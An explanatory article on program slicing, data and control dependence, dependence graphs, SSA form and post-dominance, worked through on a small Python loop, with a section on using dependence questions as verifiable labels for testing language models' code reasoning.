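# Program slicing and dependence graphs, and their use as ground truth for testing language models

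## What dependence, dependence graphs and slices are

Program slicing finds the statements in a program that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. It is a form of program analysis, which works out facts about programs from their text or from records of their runs. One statement depends on another if the other can influence the values it uses or decide whether it runs. A dependence graph represents these relations for a piece of code, and following them backwards from the chosen point gives the slice. Most of the theory dates from 1979 to 1990, when it was used by programmers looking for bugs and by designers of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Researchers now also use it to test large language models, which write and review a growing share of the world's code. The code itself determines the answer to a question about dependence, so researchers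 can check a model's answer without asking another model.

### A program of eleven lines

The Python program below reads a whole number `n` from the user. It adds up the even numbers from 1 to `n`, multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to `n`, and prints both results. For an input of 4 it prints 6 and 24.

```
1   n = int(input())
2   s = 0
3   p = 1
4   i = 1
5   while i <= n:
6       if i % 2 == 0:
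7           s = s + i
8       p = p * i
9       i = i + 1
10  print(s)
11  print(p)
```

Each numbered line counts as one statement, including the conditions on lines 5 and 6. (The condition on line 6 is true when `i` is even.) A statement defines a variable when it sets its value, and uses a variable when it reads its value. In *Program Slicing*, Mark Weiser (1984) gave every statement two sets, DEF for the variables it changes and REF for those it reads. Line 7 has `s` in DEF and both `s` and `i` in REF, since it reads the old sum before it writes the new one. Line 5 reads `i` and `n` and changes nothing.

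A control flow graph shows the order in which statements can run. It has one node for each statement, and an edge leads from one node to another if the second statement can run directly after the first. In the example, lines 1 to 5 form a straight chain. Line 5 has two outgoing edges, one to line 6 if its condition is true and one to line 10 if it is false. Line 6 also has two, one to line 7 if its condition is true and one to line 8 if it is false. Line 7 leads to line 8, line 8 to line 9, and line 9 back to line 5, which closes the loop. Line 10 leads to line 11, where the program ends. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) adds a START node before the first statement and a STOP node after the last, so that every route through the graph has a definite beginning and end.

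Some routes in such a graph are never taken, because the graph records the jumps between lines but not the arithmetic that decides which jump the program takes. For example, the route through lines 4, 5, 6 and 7 enters the loop and goes straight to the addition on the first pass. But `i` is 1 on that pass, and 1 is odd, so no run of the program takes this route, whatever the user types.

### Data dependence and control dependence

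Data dependence is the passing of a value. Ferrante and colleagues illustrate it with two assignments much like these:

```
a = b * c
d = a * e + 1
```

The second line uses the `a` that the first line computes. In general, statement B is data dependent on statement A if A defines a variable that B uses and some path from A to B does not redefine that variable. The path condition is needed because a later assignment overwrites an earlier one. *Program Slicing*, a 2008 tutorial by Gallagher and Binkley, gives an example that sets `a` to 10, then to 20, and then computes `c = a + 2`. The last line depends on the assignment of 20, not the assignment of 10.

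In the example program, line 10 is data dependent on both line 2 and line 7, because both define `s`. If the user types 1, the loop never reaches an even number, so line 10 prints the 0 from line 2. If the user types 2 or more, it prints the value from line 7. Line 5 is data dependent on line 9, even though line 9 comes later in the text, because line 5 reads the `i` that line 9 set in the previous pass of the loop. This is called a loop-carried dependence. Line 7 is data dependent on line 4 because the control-flow graph contains the path 4, 5, 6, 7 and nothing on that path redefines `i`, even though no run follows it.

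Ferrante and colleagues instead say that a data dependence exists when swapping the two statements could leave a variable with a wrong value. This agrees with the definition by use on the example above, but not on `x = a` followed by `a = 2`. Swapping those lines could give `x` a wrong value, even though no value passes from the first to the second. Such pairs matter when a compiler reorders instructions, but not when someone is tracing where a value came from, so slicing needs the definition by use.

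Control dependence concerns whether a statement runs at all:

```
if a:
    b = c * d
```

The assignment reads `c` and `d`, not `a`, but the value of `a` determines whether the assignment runs. Statement B is control dependent on statement A if taking one branch out of A guarantees that B runs and taking another may skip B. Ferrante and colleagues define this precisely in terms of paths through the control flow graph. In the example program, line 7 is control dependent on line 6, and lines 6, 8 and 9 are control dependent on line 5. Lines 10 and 11 are control dependent on neither condition, because the program eventually reaches them after the loop whichever branch it takes at line 5.

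The loop condition still affects line 11 indirectly, and the printed product varies with `n` as a result. No assignment copies `n` into `p`, and `n` appears only on line 1, where the program reads it, and on line 5, where the program compares it with `i`. Its influence reaches line 11 through a data dependence from line 1 to line 5, a control dependence from line 5 to line 8, and a data dependence from line 8 to line 11. Information flow is the influence of one variable on another through any such mixture of dependences, and a dependence trace is the chain of direct dependences that carries it.

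### The graph and the slice

The program dependence graph, or PDG, keeps the statements as nodes but replaces the edges of the control flow graph with data and control dependences. This removes any ordering that the computation does not require. The control flow graph puts lines 2, 3 and 4 in sequence, but none of them uses anything the others define, so the PDG has no edges between them and a compiler could schedule them in any order or in parallel. Ferrante and colleagues wanted a representation for compilers that target vector and parallel machines, where enforcing unnecessary ordering wastes time.

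The same graph yields slices. A slicing criterion names the place and the variables of interest, written here as (10, {`s`}) for the value of `s` at line 10. To find the backward slice, the statements that may affect that value, one starts at line 10 and walks the edges in reverse. Line 10 leads back to lines 2 and 7. Line 7 leads to line 6, its condition, and to lines 4 and 9, which set `i`. Line 6 leads to line 5, and line 5 brings in line 1, because it reads `n`. After that the walk turns up nothing new, and what remains is a smaller program:

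```
1   n = int(input())
2   s = 0
4   i = 1
5   while i <= n:
6       if i % 2 == 0:
7           s = s + i
9       i = i + 1
10  print(s)
```

It still prints 6 for an input of 4. Everything to do with the product has gone, and a programmer puzzled by a wrong sum has eight lines to read where there were eleven. (Weiser observes the variables just before the statement in the criterion runs, so on his definition line 10 itself can go too. A walk through the graph starts from line 10 and naturally counts it.)

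Following the edges in the opposite direction gives a forward slice, the statements that the criterion may affect. From the definition of `p` on line 3, it reaches only lines 8 and 11, which is useful to know before changing line 3. All of these results are static, meaning they are computed without running the program and hold for every input. A dynamic analysis covers one recorded run. For an input of 1, line 7 never executes, so a dynamic slice for the printed sum omits it.

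### Where the ideas came from

Weiser introduced slicing in a 1979 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan. *Program Slicing*, Weiser's 1981 conference paper, presented it as something programmers already did in their heads. The evidence was an experiment in which 21 experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines. Weiser then showed them fragments of code with all the variable names changed and asked whether each fragment had been part of the programs. They recognised the slice relevant to the bug in almost half of the cases, about as often as they recognised blocks of neighbouring lines and much more often than they recognised slices unrelated to the bug.

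That evidence is indirect, since people can remember lines without having assembled them into a slice. The bugs were also deliberately simple. Still, the lines of a slice are scattered through a program, and people seem unlikely to remember them together unless they had thought of them together. Weiser also built a slicer for Fortran programs. The largest program in the first trial had 380 lines, and its average slice was 100 lines long.

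Weiser computed slices from the control flow graph by repeatedly working out which variables mattered at each statement. Karl and Linda Ottenstein introduced the reverse walk through a dependence graph in 1984. Binkley and Gallagher, in their survey *Program Slicing*, credit it with making backward slices efficient to compute. Karl Ottenstein also co-wrote the 1987 compiler paper with two others. Susan Horwitz, Thomas Reps and David Binkley later joined the graphs of separate procedures into a system dependence graph, so that a slice could follow a value through a call and back. They published its full form in 1990.

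### Why dependences make good test questions

Every test needs a label, the answer recorded as correct, and reliable labels are often hard to get when testing language models. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, complain that human scoring guides drift over time and that models used as judges are biased. Questions about dependence in code avoid these problems because a program can work out the answers from the code itself. For example, line 6 does not affect the product printed on line 11, because no chain of dependences leads from one to the other, and a program can establish this by searching the graph. When one line does affect another, a tester can also ask the model for the dependence trace and check it link by link, without judging whether an explanation sounds convincing.

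Dependences are also attractive because they capture something that a passed unit test doesn't. Most coding benchmarks have a model write or repair code and then run tests on the result. Li and colleagues argue that success on these benchmarks mixes reasoning about code with knowledge of libraries, recall of familiar patterns and search for whatever satisfies the tests. The running example contains a factorial loop, which is among the most common exercises in programming. A model could reproduce such a loop from memory without being able to tell which of its lines affect the sum.

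Li and colleagues tested the related skill of working out which functions in a program call which others. They ran each program on a single fixed input and recorded the calls. Leading models pass more than 90% of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, but the strongest of the ten models in this study, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.9% on F1, which penalises both invented and missed calls. Not all of the shortfall reflects misunderstanding, because the model's typical errors included calls on branches that the program did not take on that input, and a static analysis would have counted many of those as correct.

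Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, asked models to predict what short programs return and to answer questions about the values of variables during execution. When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted the output correctly for all of several equivalent versions of the code on about 85% of problems, but it answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. Asking it to reason step by step raised the 19% to 65%, so part of the gap came from how the questions were asked, and part remained.

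Predicting values tests a model on one input at a time. In *CoRe*, a separate benchmark despite the name, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that such tests miss the branches the chosen input does not reach. They test models on static dependences instead, and justify this partly with real security flaws. In one flaw, in the web framework Apache Struts, untrusted text from a web request passes through an assignment into an expression that the program then uses in a critical operation, which is a data dependence. In another, in the BABEL routing daemon, input triggers a faulty memory copy only if it gets past five conditions, which form a chain of control dependences. A model that cannot trace such chains may still catch some bugs by how they look, but there seems little reason to rely on it.

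*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which a DeepSeek model predicted the outputs of short Python programs step by step, and the researchers checked 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as the number of loop passes. The experiment suggests that easy dependence questions will teach us very little about a current model. Harder questions may still be useful, because the model chose which claims to make, and it made them about programs whose outputs it almost always predicted correctly. A benchmark can include longer programs and relations that a model would not have mentioned.

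No algorithm can find exactly the dependences that occur, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, so tools use conservative analysis, which reports every dependence that might exist (such as line 7's dependence on line 4 through `i`), including some that do not. The correct answer therefore depends on the definition chosen, so the sample prompt in *CORE*, a poster by Xie, Zheng and colleagues, instructs the model to assume that every condition can be either true or false.

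## Finding the data dependences in a program

Someone could find data dependences by hand, by checking the paths between every definition of a variable and every use of it. This is manageable for eleven lines but impractical for longer programs. The textbook chapter *Dependence and Data Flow Models* points out that even a program without loops can have exponentially more paths than statements. A loop adds paths without limit. Analysis tools therefore work out which definitions reach each line, using the results for the lines that can run immediately before it. A definition reaches a line if some path leads from one to the other without redefining the variable.

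### Setting up the equations

The first step is to list the variables that each line defines and uses. Assignments define variables, and a function defines its parameters when it receives them. Uses include variables in conditions, call arguments, returned values and the right-hand sides of assignments. No line of the example program defines more than one variable, so a line number is enough to identify a definition. The seven definitions are on lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9.

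| Line | Defines | Uses | Other definitions of the same variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n` | | |
| 2 | `s` | | 7 |
| 3 | `p` | | 8 |
| 4 | `i` | | 9 |
| 5 | | `i`, `n` | |
| 6 | | `i` | |
| 7 | `s` | `s`, `i` | 2 |
| 8 | `p` | `p`, `i` | 3 |
| 9 | `i` | `i` | 4 |
| 10 | | `s` | |
| 11 | | `p` | |

Each line also has two sets. IN holds the definitions that reach the line, and OUT holds those in force just after it. Two equations connect them:

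```
IN(b)  = the union of OUT(a) for every line a that can run directly before b
OUT(b) = what b defines, plus (IN(b) minus what b overwrites)
```

The last column of the table shows what each line overwrites. Line 7, for instance, replaces the definition of `s` from line 2 with its own and leaves the definitions of `n`, `p` and `i` alone. Line 8 can follow either line 6 or line 7, so its IN set is the union of their OUT sets and contains both definitions of `s`. Taking the union makes the analysis conservative, because it includes any definition that arrives by at least one route. Before a compiler reuses the result of an earlier calculation, however, it must check that the result is available on every route, so the same method takes the intersection instead.

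### Solving them

The equations are circular because line 5 can follow line 9 as well as line 4, and the definitions that reach line 9 get there through line 5. The equations can be solved by starting with every OUT set empty, applying both equations to each line in order, and repeating until a full round changes nothing.

| Line | IN after the first round | Added in the second round |
|---|---|---|
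| 1 | none | |
| 2 | 1 | |
| 3 | 1, 2 | |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 8, 9 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 | 9 |
| 10, 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |

In the first round, OUT(9) is still empty when the procedure gets to line 5, so only four definitions reach that line: `n` from line 1, `s` from line 2, `p` from line 3 and `i` from line 4. By the end of the round, OUT(9) contains lines 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9. It includes line 2 because a pass through the loop may skip line 7, but not line 3, because every pass overwrites `p` on line 8.

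In the second round, these definitions flow back to line 5, which now has all seven, and from there to the lines below. The third round changes nothing, because line 9 is the only line that leads back to the top of the loop and OUT(9) was the same in the second round as in the first.

The procedure always stops because the sets can only grow and the number of definitions is finite. Lam's *Introduction to Data Flow Analysis* stresses the importance of starting from empty sets. Suppose the program had a twelfth line, `x = 5`, and every set started full. Definition 12 would be in OUT(9), so it would be in IN(5), and since nothing in the loop overwrites `x`, it would be in OUT(9) again. Both equations would hold, although no path leads from line 12 back into the loop. Starting from empty sets gives the smallest solution, which contains only definitions that some path carries.

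Two refinements make this fast on large programs. Lam stores each set as a row of bits, one per definition, so a computer can combine many definitions in one operation. *Dependence and Data Flow Models* gives a version with a worklist, which revisits a line only when the OUT set of a line before it has changed.

### The nineteen dependences

The last step is to check each use against the IN set of its line. Line 10 uses `s`, and the definitions of `s` in IN(10) are on lines 2 and 7, so line 10 is data dependent on both. Doing the same for every use gives nineteen dependences.

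| Line that uses the value | Variable | Lines the value may come from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `n` | 1 |
| 5 | `i` | 4, 9 |
| 6 | `i` | 4, 9 |
| 7 | `s` | 2, 7 |
| 7 | `i` | 4, 9 |
| 8 | `p` | 3, 8 |
| 8 | `i` | 4, 9 |
| 9 | `i` | 4, 9 |
| 10 | `s` | 2, 7 |
| 11 | `p` | 3, 8 |

Seven of the data dependences are loop-carried. Five start at line 9, which sets the `i` that lines 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 read in the next pass. The other two are from line 7 to itself and from line 8 to itself, because each line uses the previous value of its running sum or product to compute the next.

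Eighteen of the nineteen dependences occur on some input. For example, when the input is 0, the program skips the loop, so line 11 prints the 1 from line 3. When the input is 4, line 7 runs twice, so the second addition reads the result of the first. The dependence of line 7 on line 4 never occurs.

A single pass through the code from top to bottom can miss dependences. One round of the equations finds only ten of the nineteen in the example program. It misses all seven loop-carried dependences, and also 7 to 10 and 8 to 11, because a value can only leave the loop through line 5. A cruder scan, which links each use of a variable only to the latest definition before it in the text, also finds ten. It finds 7 to 10 and 8 to 11 but misses 2 to 10, 3 to 11 and all the loop-carried dependences. At least one benchmark for language models takes its labels from a scan of this kind. Such a scan finds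 no dependence of line 7 on line 9, so a model that correctly reports one is marked wrong.

### Flow, anti and output dependence

All nineteen dependences run from a write to a read of the value written. These are usually called flow dependences, and compilers also have to track two other kinds. An anti dependence runs from a read to a later write of the same variable. For example, line 7 reads `i`, and line 9 then overwrites it. An output dependence runs from one write to a later write of the same variable, as from line 2 to line 7, which both set `s`. Ferrante and colleagues' definition, which is based on swapping statements, covers all three kinds.

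*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) notes that slicing needs only flow dependence. In the running program, the printed product depends on line 9, which advances `i`. If slicing also followed anti dependences, line 9 would depend on line 7 because line 7 reads `i` before line 9 changes it, and the slice for the product would include the whole computation of the sum.

Tip adds that a slicer can also ignore whether a flow dependence is loop-carried, since it follows all flow dependences in the same way. Someone writing test questions has more reason to record the difference, because a reader who looks only at earlier lines can miss the source of a loop-carried dependence.

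### Giving every definition its own name

Most of the work above arises because variables have several definitions. Static single assignment (SSA) form is a version of the program in which every variable has exactly one definition. SSA form was already known, but the difficulty of constructing it efficiently had discouraged its use in compilers. *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph* (Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues, 1991) gave an efficient way to construct it.

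In code without branches the rewriting is simple numbering. The first assignment to `s` becomes `s1`, the next becomes `s2`, and each use takes the number of the assignment that reaches it. Where two routes meet, a use may have two candidates. SSA form puts an extra assignment there, a phi-function, whose value is that of whichever candidate belongs to the route the program has just taken. The running program needs four:

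```
1    n1 = int(input())
2    s1 = 0
3    p1 = 1
4    i1 = 1
     s2 = phi(s1, s4)
     p2 = phi(p1, p3)
     i2 = phi(i1, i3)
5    while i2 <= n1:
6        if i2 % 2 == 0:
7            s3 = s2 + i2
         s4 = phi(s2, s3)
8        p3 = p2 * i2
9        i3 = i2 + 1
10   print(s2)
11   print(p2)
```

The three phi-functions above line 5 take effect each time the program reaches that line. `s2` gets the value of `s1` if the program came from line 4, and the value of `s4` if it came from line 9.

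It would be safe to put a phi-function for every variable at every point where routes meet, which here would mean eight phi-functions, for four variables at two meeting points. Cytron and colleagues find the necessary ones by working out which lines the program can reach only by passing through each definition. Line 8 is not such a line for the definition on line 7, because the program can also reach it directly from line 6, so `s` needs a phi-function just before line 8. That phi-function is itself a definition. The program can reach lines 8 and 9 only through it, but the loop then goes back to line 5, which the program can also reach from line 4, so `s` needs another phi-function there.

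SSA form reduces the number of links. The variable `i` has two definitions and five uses, and every definition reaches every use, giving ten of the nineteen dependences. In SSA form, all five uses point to `i2`, which points to `i1` and `i3`, for a total of seven links. The reduction is much larger for a variable with many definitions and uses. Without SSA form, it can have as many links as its number of definitions multiplied by its number of uses, but in SSA form it cannot have more links than the control flow graph has edges.

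The original dependences are easy to recover by following the phi-functions back to assignments in the source. `print(s2)` leads back to `s1`, defined on line 2, and through `s4` to `s3`, defined on line 7. Anyone taking labels from a compiler that works on SSA form has to do this, because phi-functions are not lines of the source program, so a question cannot sensibly refer to them.

### Arrays

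So far an assignment has always replaced the whole of the old value. Assigning to one element of an array (in Python, usually a list) does not:

```
a[1] = 0
a[k] = 1
x = a[1]
```

`x` becomes 1 if `k` is 1, and 0 otherwise. Without the value of `k`, an analysis cannot determine whether the second line overwrites the element that the third line reads, and no algorithm can answer such questions for every program.

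In one conservative treatment, an assignment to an array element adds a definition without removing any, so the third line depends directly on both of the others. Another treats the assignment as reading the whole old array and writing a whole new one, so the third line depends directly on the second, and the second on the first. Both give the same slice, but the third line depends directly on the first line only under the first treatment, so a benchmark that tests direct dependences has to specify which treatment it uses.

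An analysis that treats an array as one variable also reports dependences that do not exist. Suppose the example program kept the sum in `t[0]` and the product in `t[1]`. If the analysis ignored the indices, each printed result would appear to depend on both calculations, and slicing could not separate them. Tools can tell fixed indices such as 0 and 1 apart, but indices that change in a loop are harder. In a loop that raises `k` by one on each pass, `a[k] = a[k-1] + 1` and `a[k] = a[k] + 1` both read and write the same array, but only the first reads what the previous pass wrote. Two names can also refer to the same list. To handle such pointers and aliases, Gallagher and Binkley replace "variable" with "location" in the definition of data dependence.

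### What counts as one dependence

A labeller also has to choose what a dependence connects. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (2024) used pairs of statements, which its models identified by line number, as in the nineteen above. Line pairs are easy to write and check, but they lose information when a line does several things at once. For example, when the Python statement `a, b = b, a + b` repeats in a loop, a line pair records only that the statement depends on itself, not that the new `a` comes only from the old `b` while the new `b` comes from both old values.

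Xie and colleagues use variable instances for this reason or one like it.

The benchmark's prompt identifies a variable instance by its name and line number, so `(s,7)` is the `s` on line 7, according to the benchmark's poster. This is ambiguous because line 7 both reads an old `s` and writes a new one, so the instructions have to specify which is meant. The same choice arises in slicing, where Tip notes that one may ask for a variable's value before or after a statement.

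Coarser descriptions are common too. *Exploring Code Analysis* (2023) uses questions about pairs of variables, without line numbers. This reduces the nineteen dependences to five: `s` on `i`, `p` on `i`, and each of `s`, `p` and `i` on itself. The nine that end at a condition or a `print` are dropped because those lines define no variable. Software testers often describe dependences between basic blocks, which are runs of statements that always execute together. This leaves twelve dependences in the running example. Compilers usually describe dependences more finely, linking individual operators and operands.

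The other choice is between direct and transitive dependence. In the three assignments `a = input()`, `b = a * 2` and `c = b + 1`, the last depends directly on the second and only transitively on the first. *Exploring Code Analysis* counts both kinds. For the running program, following chains of data dependences adds four pairs to the nineteen, because lines 10 and 11 also depend on lines 4 and 9, through the values of `i` that went into the sum and the product. So the answer to "does line 10 depend on line 4?" is no if only direct dependences count and yes if transitive ones count too, and a model that assumes the wrong convention can get it wrong without misreading the program.

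Even the longer list does not include a dependence of line 10 on line 1, because the number the user types affects the sum only through the condition on line 5.

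## Finding the control dependences in a program

In a short program, the indentation shows which lines a condition controls. Line 7 is indented under the condition on line 6, which is indented under the condition on line 5. But indentation is unreliable when a program contains a `break`, a `return` or a call that may not return, so analysis tools use the control flow graph instead.

### The definition

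Ferrante and colleagues start from a relation called post-dominance. Line B post-dominates line A if every path from A to the end of the program passes through B. In the running program, line 8 post-dominates line 6, because the program reaches line 8 whether or not it performs the addition on line 7. Line 7 does not, because the program can skip it. Line 10 post-dominates all the lines above it.

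Line B is control dependent on line A if two conditions hold:

1. Some path leads from A to B, and B post-dominates every line between them on that path.
2. B does not post-dominate A.

The first condition means that one way out of A makes B certain to run. The second means that when the program reaches A, it may still never run B. For example, line 8 is control dependent on line 5. Line 6 is the only line between them on the path 5, 6, 8, and line 8 post-dominates line 6. But at line 5 the program may leave the loop and never reach line 8.

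Line 7 depends directly on line 6, which depends on line 5, so line 7 depends on line 5 only transitively. Every path from line 5 to line 7 goes through line 6, where the program can still branch away from line 7, so the first condition fails for lines 5 and 7. Some definitions also count transitive dependences. Ranganath, Amtoft and colleagues show in *A New Foundation for Control Dependence and Slicing for Modern Program Structures* that one of these, Podgurski and Clarke's "strong control dependence" from 1990, gives the same slices as the standard definition, because a slicer follows transitive dependences anyway. The two definitions can still give different answers about whether one particular line depends on another.

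The loop condition on line 5 depends on itself, because its value determines whether the program tests it again. The path 5, 6, 8, 9, 5 meets the first condition, because from anywhere inside the loop the program must come back to line 5. The second condition holds automatically, because Ferrante and colleagues leave out the starting line when they look at the paths from it, so no line post-dominates itself. Cytron and colleagues let every line post-dominate itself and adjust the second condition to compensate, which yields the same dependences.

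In *Interprocedural Control Dependence*, Sinha, Harrold and Rothermel use an equivalent definition that is easier to check by hand. B is control dependent on A if B post-dominates some but not all of the lines that can come directly after A. Here a line does post-dominate itself. Lines 7 and 8 can both come directly after line 6. Line 7 post-dominates itself but not line 8, so it depends on line 6. Line 9 post-dominates both, so it doesn't depend on line 6.

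### Climbing the tree

Checking the definition for every pair of lines would be slow. Ferrante and colleagues first arrange the lines in a post-dominator tree, where the parent of each line is its nearest post-dominator, the first line that the program is certain to reach after it. They also add an ENTRY node with one branch to START and another straight to STOP, which stands for whatever causes the program to run at all. For the running program the tree looks like this, with each node indented under its parent:

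```
STOP
    ENTRY
    11
        10
            5
                4
                    3
                        2
                            1
                                START
                9
                    8
                        6
                        7
```

Lines 6 and 7 are side by side because line 8 is the nearest certain line after both of them.

The algorithm then finds every edge of the control flow graph that leads from a node A to a node B where B does not post-dominate A. For each edge, it climbs the tree from B, stops just before A's parent, and marks every node it visits as control dependent on A. The running example has three such edges.

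| Edge | Nodes marked on the climb | Climb stops before |
|---|---|---|
| ENTRY to START | START, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | STOP |
| 5 to 6 | 6, 8, 9, 5 | 10 |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 8 |

Every line on the climb is certain to run once the program steps from A to B. A's parent and everything above it are certain to run whichever way the program leaves A, so they do not depend on A. The climb always reaches A's parent, because a line that is certain to run after A is also certain to run after any step out of A. For the edge from 5 to 6, the climb passes through line 5 itself on the way to line 10, so the algorithm finds that the loop condition depends on itself, which can happen only in a loop.

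The program has five control dependences between lines, including line 5's dependence on itself. Lines 1 to 5, 10 and 11 depend on program entry. Data dependences alone did not connect line 1 to line 10, and the control dependences of line 6 on line 5 and of line 7 on line 6 supply the missing links.

### What it costs

Building the tree takes time nearly proportional to the number of lines. The climbs can take longer because each may pass through most of the tree. In the worst case, the total time grows with the square of the number of lines.

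Cytron and colleagues found a faster method using dominance frontiers, which they also use to decide where to put phi-functions. The dominance frontier of a line consists of the first lines beyond the region that the program can enter only through that line. Line 8, for instance, is in the frontier of line 7. If every edge of the control flow graph is reversed, a line's dominance frontier is the set of conditions it depends on. Going backwards from line 8, one first reaches lines 7 and 6, which always lead to line 8, and then line 5, which does not always, so line 8 depends on line 5.

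This method takes time proportional to the number of edges in the graph plus the total size of the frontiers. Cytron and colleagues give evidence that this total usually grows only in proportion to the program's size. It can grow much faster when a program nests loops that test their condition at the bottom. Pingali and Bilardi calculate in *Control Dependence, Program Analyses and The Roman Chariots Problem* that *n* such nested loops produce *n*(*n* + 3) dependences, which is 130 for ten loops.

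Pingali and Bilardi avoid writing out the list. The lines that depend on one edge always form an unbroken path up the tree, so they only need to store the path's two ends, such as 6 and 5 for the edge from line 5 to line 6. Cytron, Ferrante and Sarkar conjectured in 1990 that looking up a line's conditions quickly would need storage that grows with the square of the program's size. Pingali and Bilardi add a limited amount of extra information to the tree and get quick lookups with storage that grows only in proportion to the program's size.

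### Where indentation misleads

In the running program, the indentation gives every control dependence between lines except that of line 5 on itself. Now suppose the programmer wants to stop once the product is large, and adds two lines before line 8:

```
5   while i <= n:
6       if i % 2 == 0:
7           s = s + i
7a      if p > 1000:
7b          break
8       p = p * i
9       i = i + 1
10  print(s)
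11  print(p)
```

Lines 8 and 9 have not moved, and neither is nested under line 7a, but the program now reaches them only if the condition on line 7a is false. In the new tree, line 10 is the parent of both line 5 and line 7a, because it is the first line that the program is certain to reach from either. The climb for the edge from 7a to 8 therefore passes through lines 8, 9 and 5 before it stops.

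| Line | Depends on, without the early exit | Depends on, with the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | entry, 5 | entry, 7a |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 7a | | 5 |
| 7b | | 7a |
| 8, 9 | 5 | 7a |
| 10, 11 | entry | entry |

Someone who inferred dependences from indentation would miss that lines 5, 8 and 9 depend on line 7a, and language models make mistakes of this kind too. They would also report that lines 5, 8 and 9 depend directly on line 5, which is no longer true. Lines 8 and 9 now depend on line 5 only through line 7a, and line 5 no longer depends directly on itself because its condition being true does not guarantee that it will be tested again.

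The change also affects the sum, because line 7a reads `p` and helps decide whether the loop continues. The product now influences how many even numbers the program adds. For an input of 10, the original program prints 30 and 3628800. The new version reaches a product of 5040 on the seventh pass, adds 8 to the sum on the eighth and then leaves the loop, so it prints 20 and 5040. The slice for the printed sum now has to include the statements that compute the product, which it used to leave out.

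Control dependences vary with the kind of jump and its position. With `continue` in place of `break`, lines 8 and 9 would still depend on line 7a, but line 5 would depend on itself again, since the program would always return to the test. If line 7b ended the program, lines 10 and 11 would depend on line 5, because the program could reach them only when the loop condition was false. If the program stopped right after line 1 whenever `n` was negative, lines 2 to 5, 10 and 11 would all depend directly on the check on `n`, even though their indentation would be the same.

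### Exits inside calls

A program can also end inside a procedure that it calls, with no `break` or `return` in the calling code to warn the reader. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a program of three procedures. The main procedure has a loop that calls a second procedure, which begins by calling a third, and the third ends the program if a running sum exceeds 100. Every line after a call depends on that test, because the program gets past the call only if the sum is at most 100. Even the loop condition in the main procedure depends on it.

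Sinha and colleagues computed the program's control dependences both by analysing each procedure separately and by analysing the whole program. Each method found fourteen, but only seven were the same, so the separate analysis missed half of the program's dependences, and half of those it reported were wrong. To see how often this problem might arise, they examined 73 C programs and found that 46 could end inside a procedure other than the main one. This suggests that the situation is common in C, but it doesn't show how many dependences change in a typical program.

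One solution is to replace every call with a copy of the procedure it calls and then run the usual algorithm. For one video player, this increased the graph from 4,705 nodes to 278,267, and the copying never ends if a procedure calls itself. Sinha and colleagues' method needs less computation. It adds an artificial condition after each call that may not return, with one branch to the next line and another to the exit. The usual algorithm then finds which lines depend on the artificial condition, and a further step replaces that condition with the real tests inside the called procedures.

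Exceptions, which are errors that interrupt the normal order of execution, have the same effect. Line 1 of the running example fails if the user types a word instead of a number, and none of the other lines then runs. If an analysis counts this possibility, lines 2 to 5, 10 and 11 are control dependent on line 1, although line 1 contains no condition. Many ordinary Python operations can raise exceptions, so counting them all would add dependences almost everywhere. Anyone writing questions about control dependence has to state whether exceptions count.

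### Loops that may never end

Deleting line 9 from the running example leaves `i` at 1, so for any input of 1 or more the loop never ends and the program prints nothing. Whether lines 10 and 11 run then depends on the condition on line 5, but the standard definition gives them no control dependence on it. This is because post-dominance is defined only over paths that reach the end of the program. That excludes the infinite loop, and all the remaining paths pass through lines 10 and 11.

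The slices for lines 10 and 11 still include the loop, because those lines print values that the loop computes. If we added a twelfth line, `print("done")`, its slice would contain no other line, because it uses no variables and depends only on program entry. A programmer who used a slicer to find out why "done" never appears would therefore get a program that always prints it.

Podgurski and Clarke's weak control dependence, also from 1990, covers such cases. It uses a stricter form of post-dominance. B strongly post-dominates A if B post-dominates A and there is a limit to how many steps the program can take from A before it reaches B. B is weakly control dependent on A if B strongly post-dominates one of the lines that can come directly after A but not another. Line 10 strongly post-dominates itself but not line 6, because a path can go around the loop any number of times before it reaches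 line 10. So lines 10 and 11 are both weakly control dependent on line 5.

The same is true of the original program, which includes line 9, because the control flow graph does not show what that line does to `i`. The original loop always ends, since `i` eventually exceeds `n`, but no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ends. A definition that allows for endless loops therefore includes some dependences that never matter in practice, unless a separate analysis proves that the loop stops.

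Podgurski and Clarke still assume that the program has an end that every line can reach. Many programs have no such end. For example, a web server or the event loop of a graphical interface runs until something outside stops it. One workaround is to add an artificial edge from a line in the endless loop to an end node, but Ranganath and colleagues show that this edge can create false dependences and remove real ones. Their own termination-sensitive definition needs no end node. It says that B depends on A if the program is certain to reach B after taking one branch out of A, but may never reach B after taking another, because it runs forever or stops first. On graphs with a single end that every line can reach, this definition agrees with weak control dependence.

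They also give a termination-insensitive definition, which ignores the possibility that a loop the program could leave runs forever. It agrees with the standard definition on ordinary programs. Instead of the end node, it uses any group of lines that the program can never leave once it enters, such as the body of an event loop.

Danicic, Barraclough and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying theory of control dependence*, unified these definitions by looking at sets of lines instead of pairs. When some lines of a program are deleted, it must still be clear where the program goes next. A set of kept lines is weakly control-closed if, from any deleted line that the program can reach from the set, there is at most one kept line it can come to first. The slice for the sum keeps lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. This set is closed because the first kept line after line 3 is always line 4, the first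 after line 8 is always line 9, and there is none after line 11. If line 6 were deleted too, the next kept line could be either 7 or 9, and no kept line would determine which.

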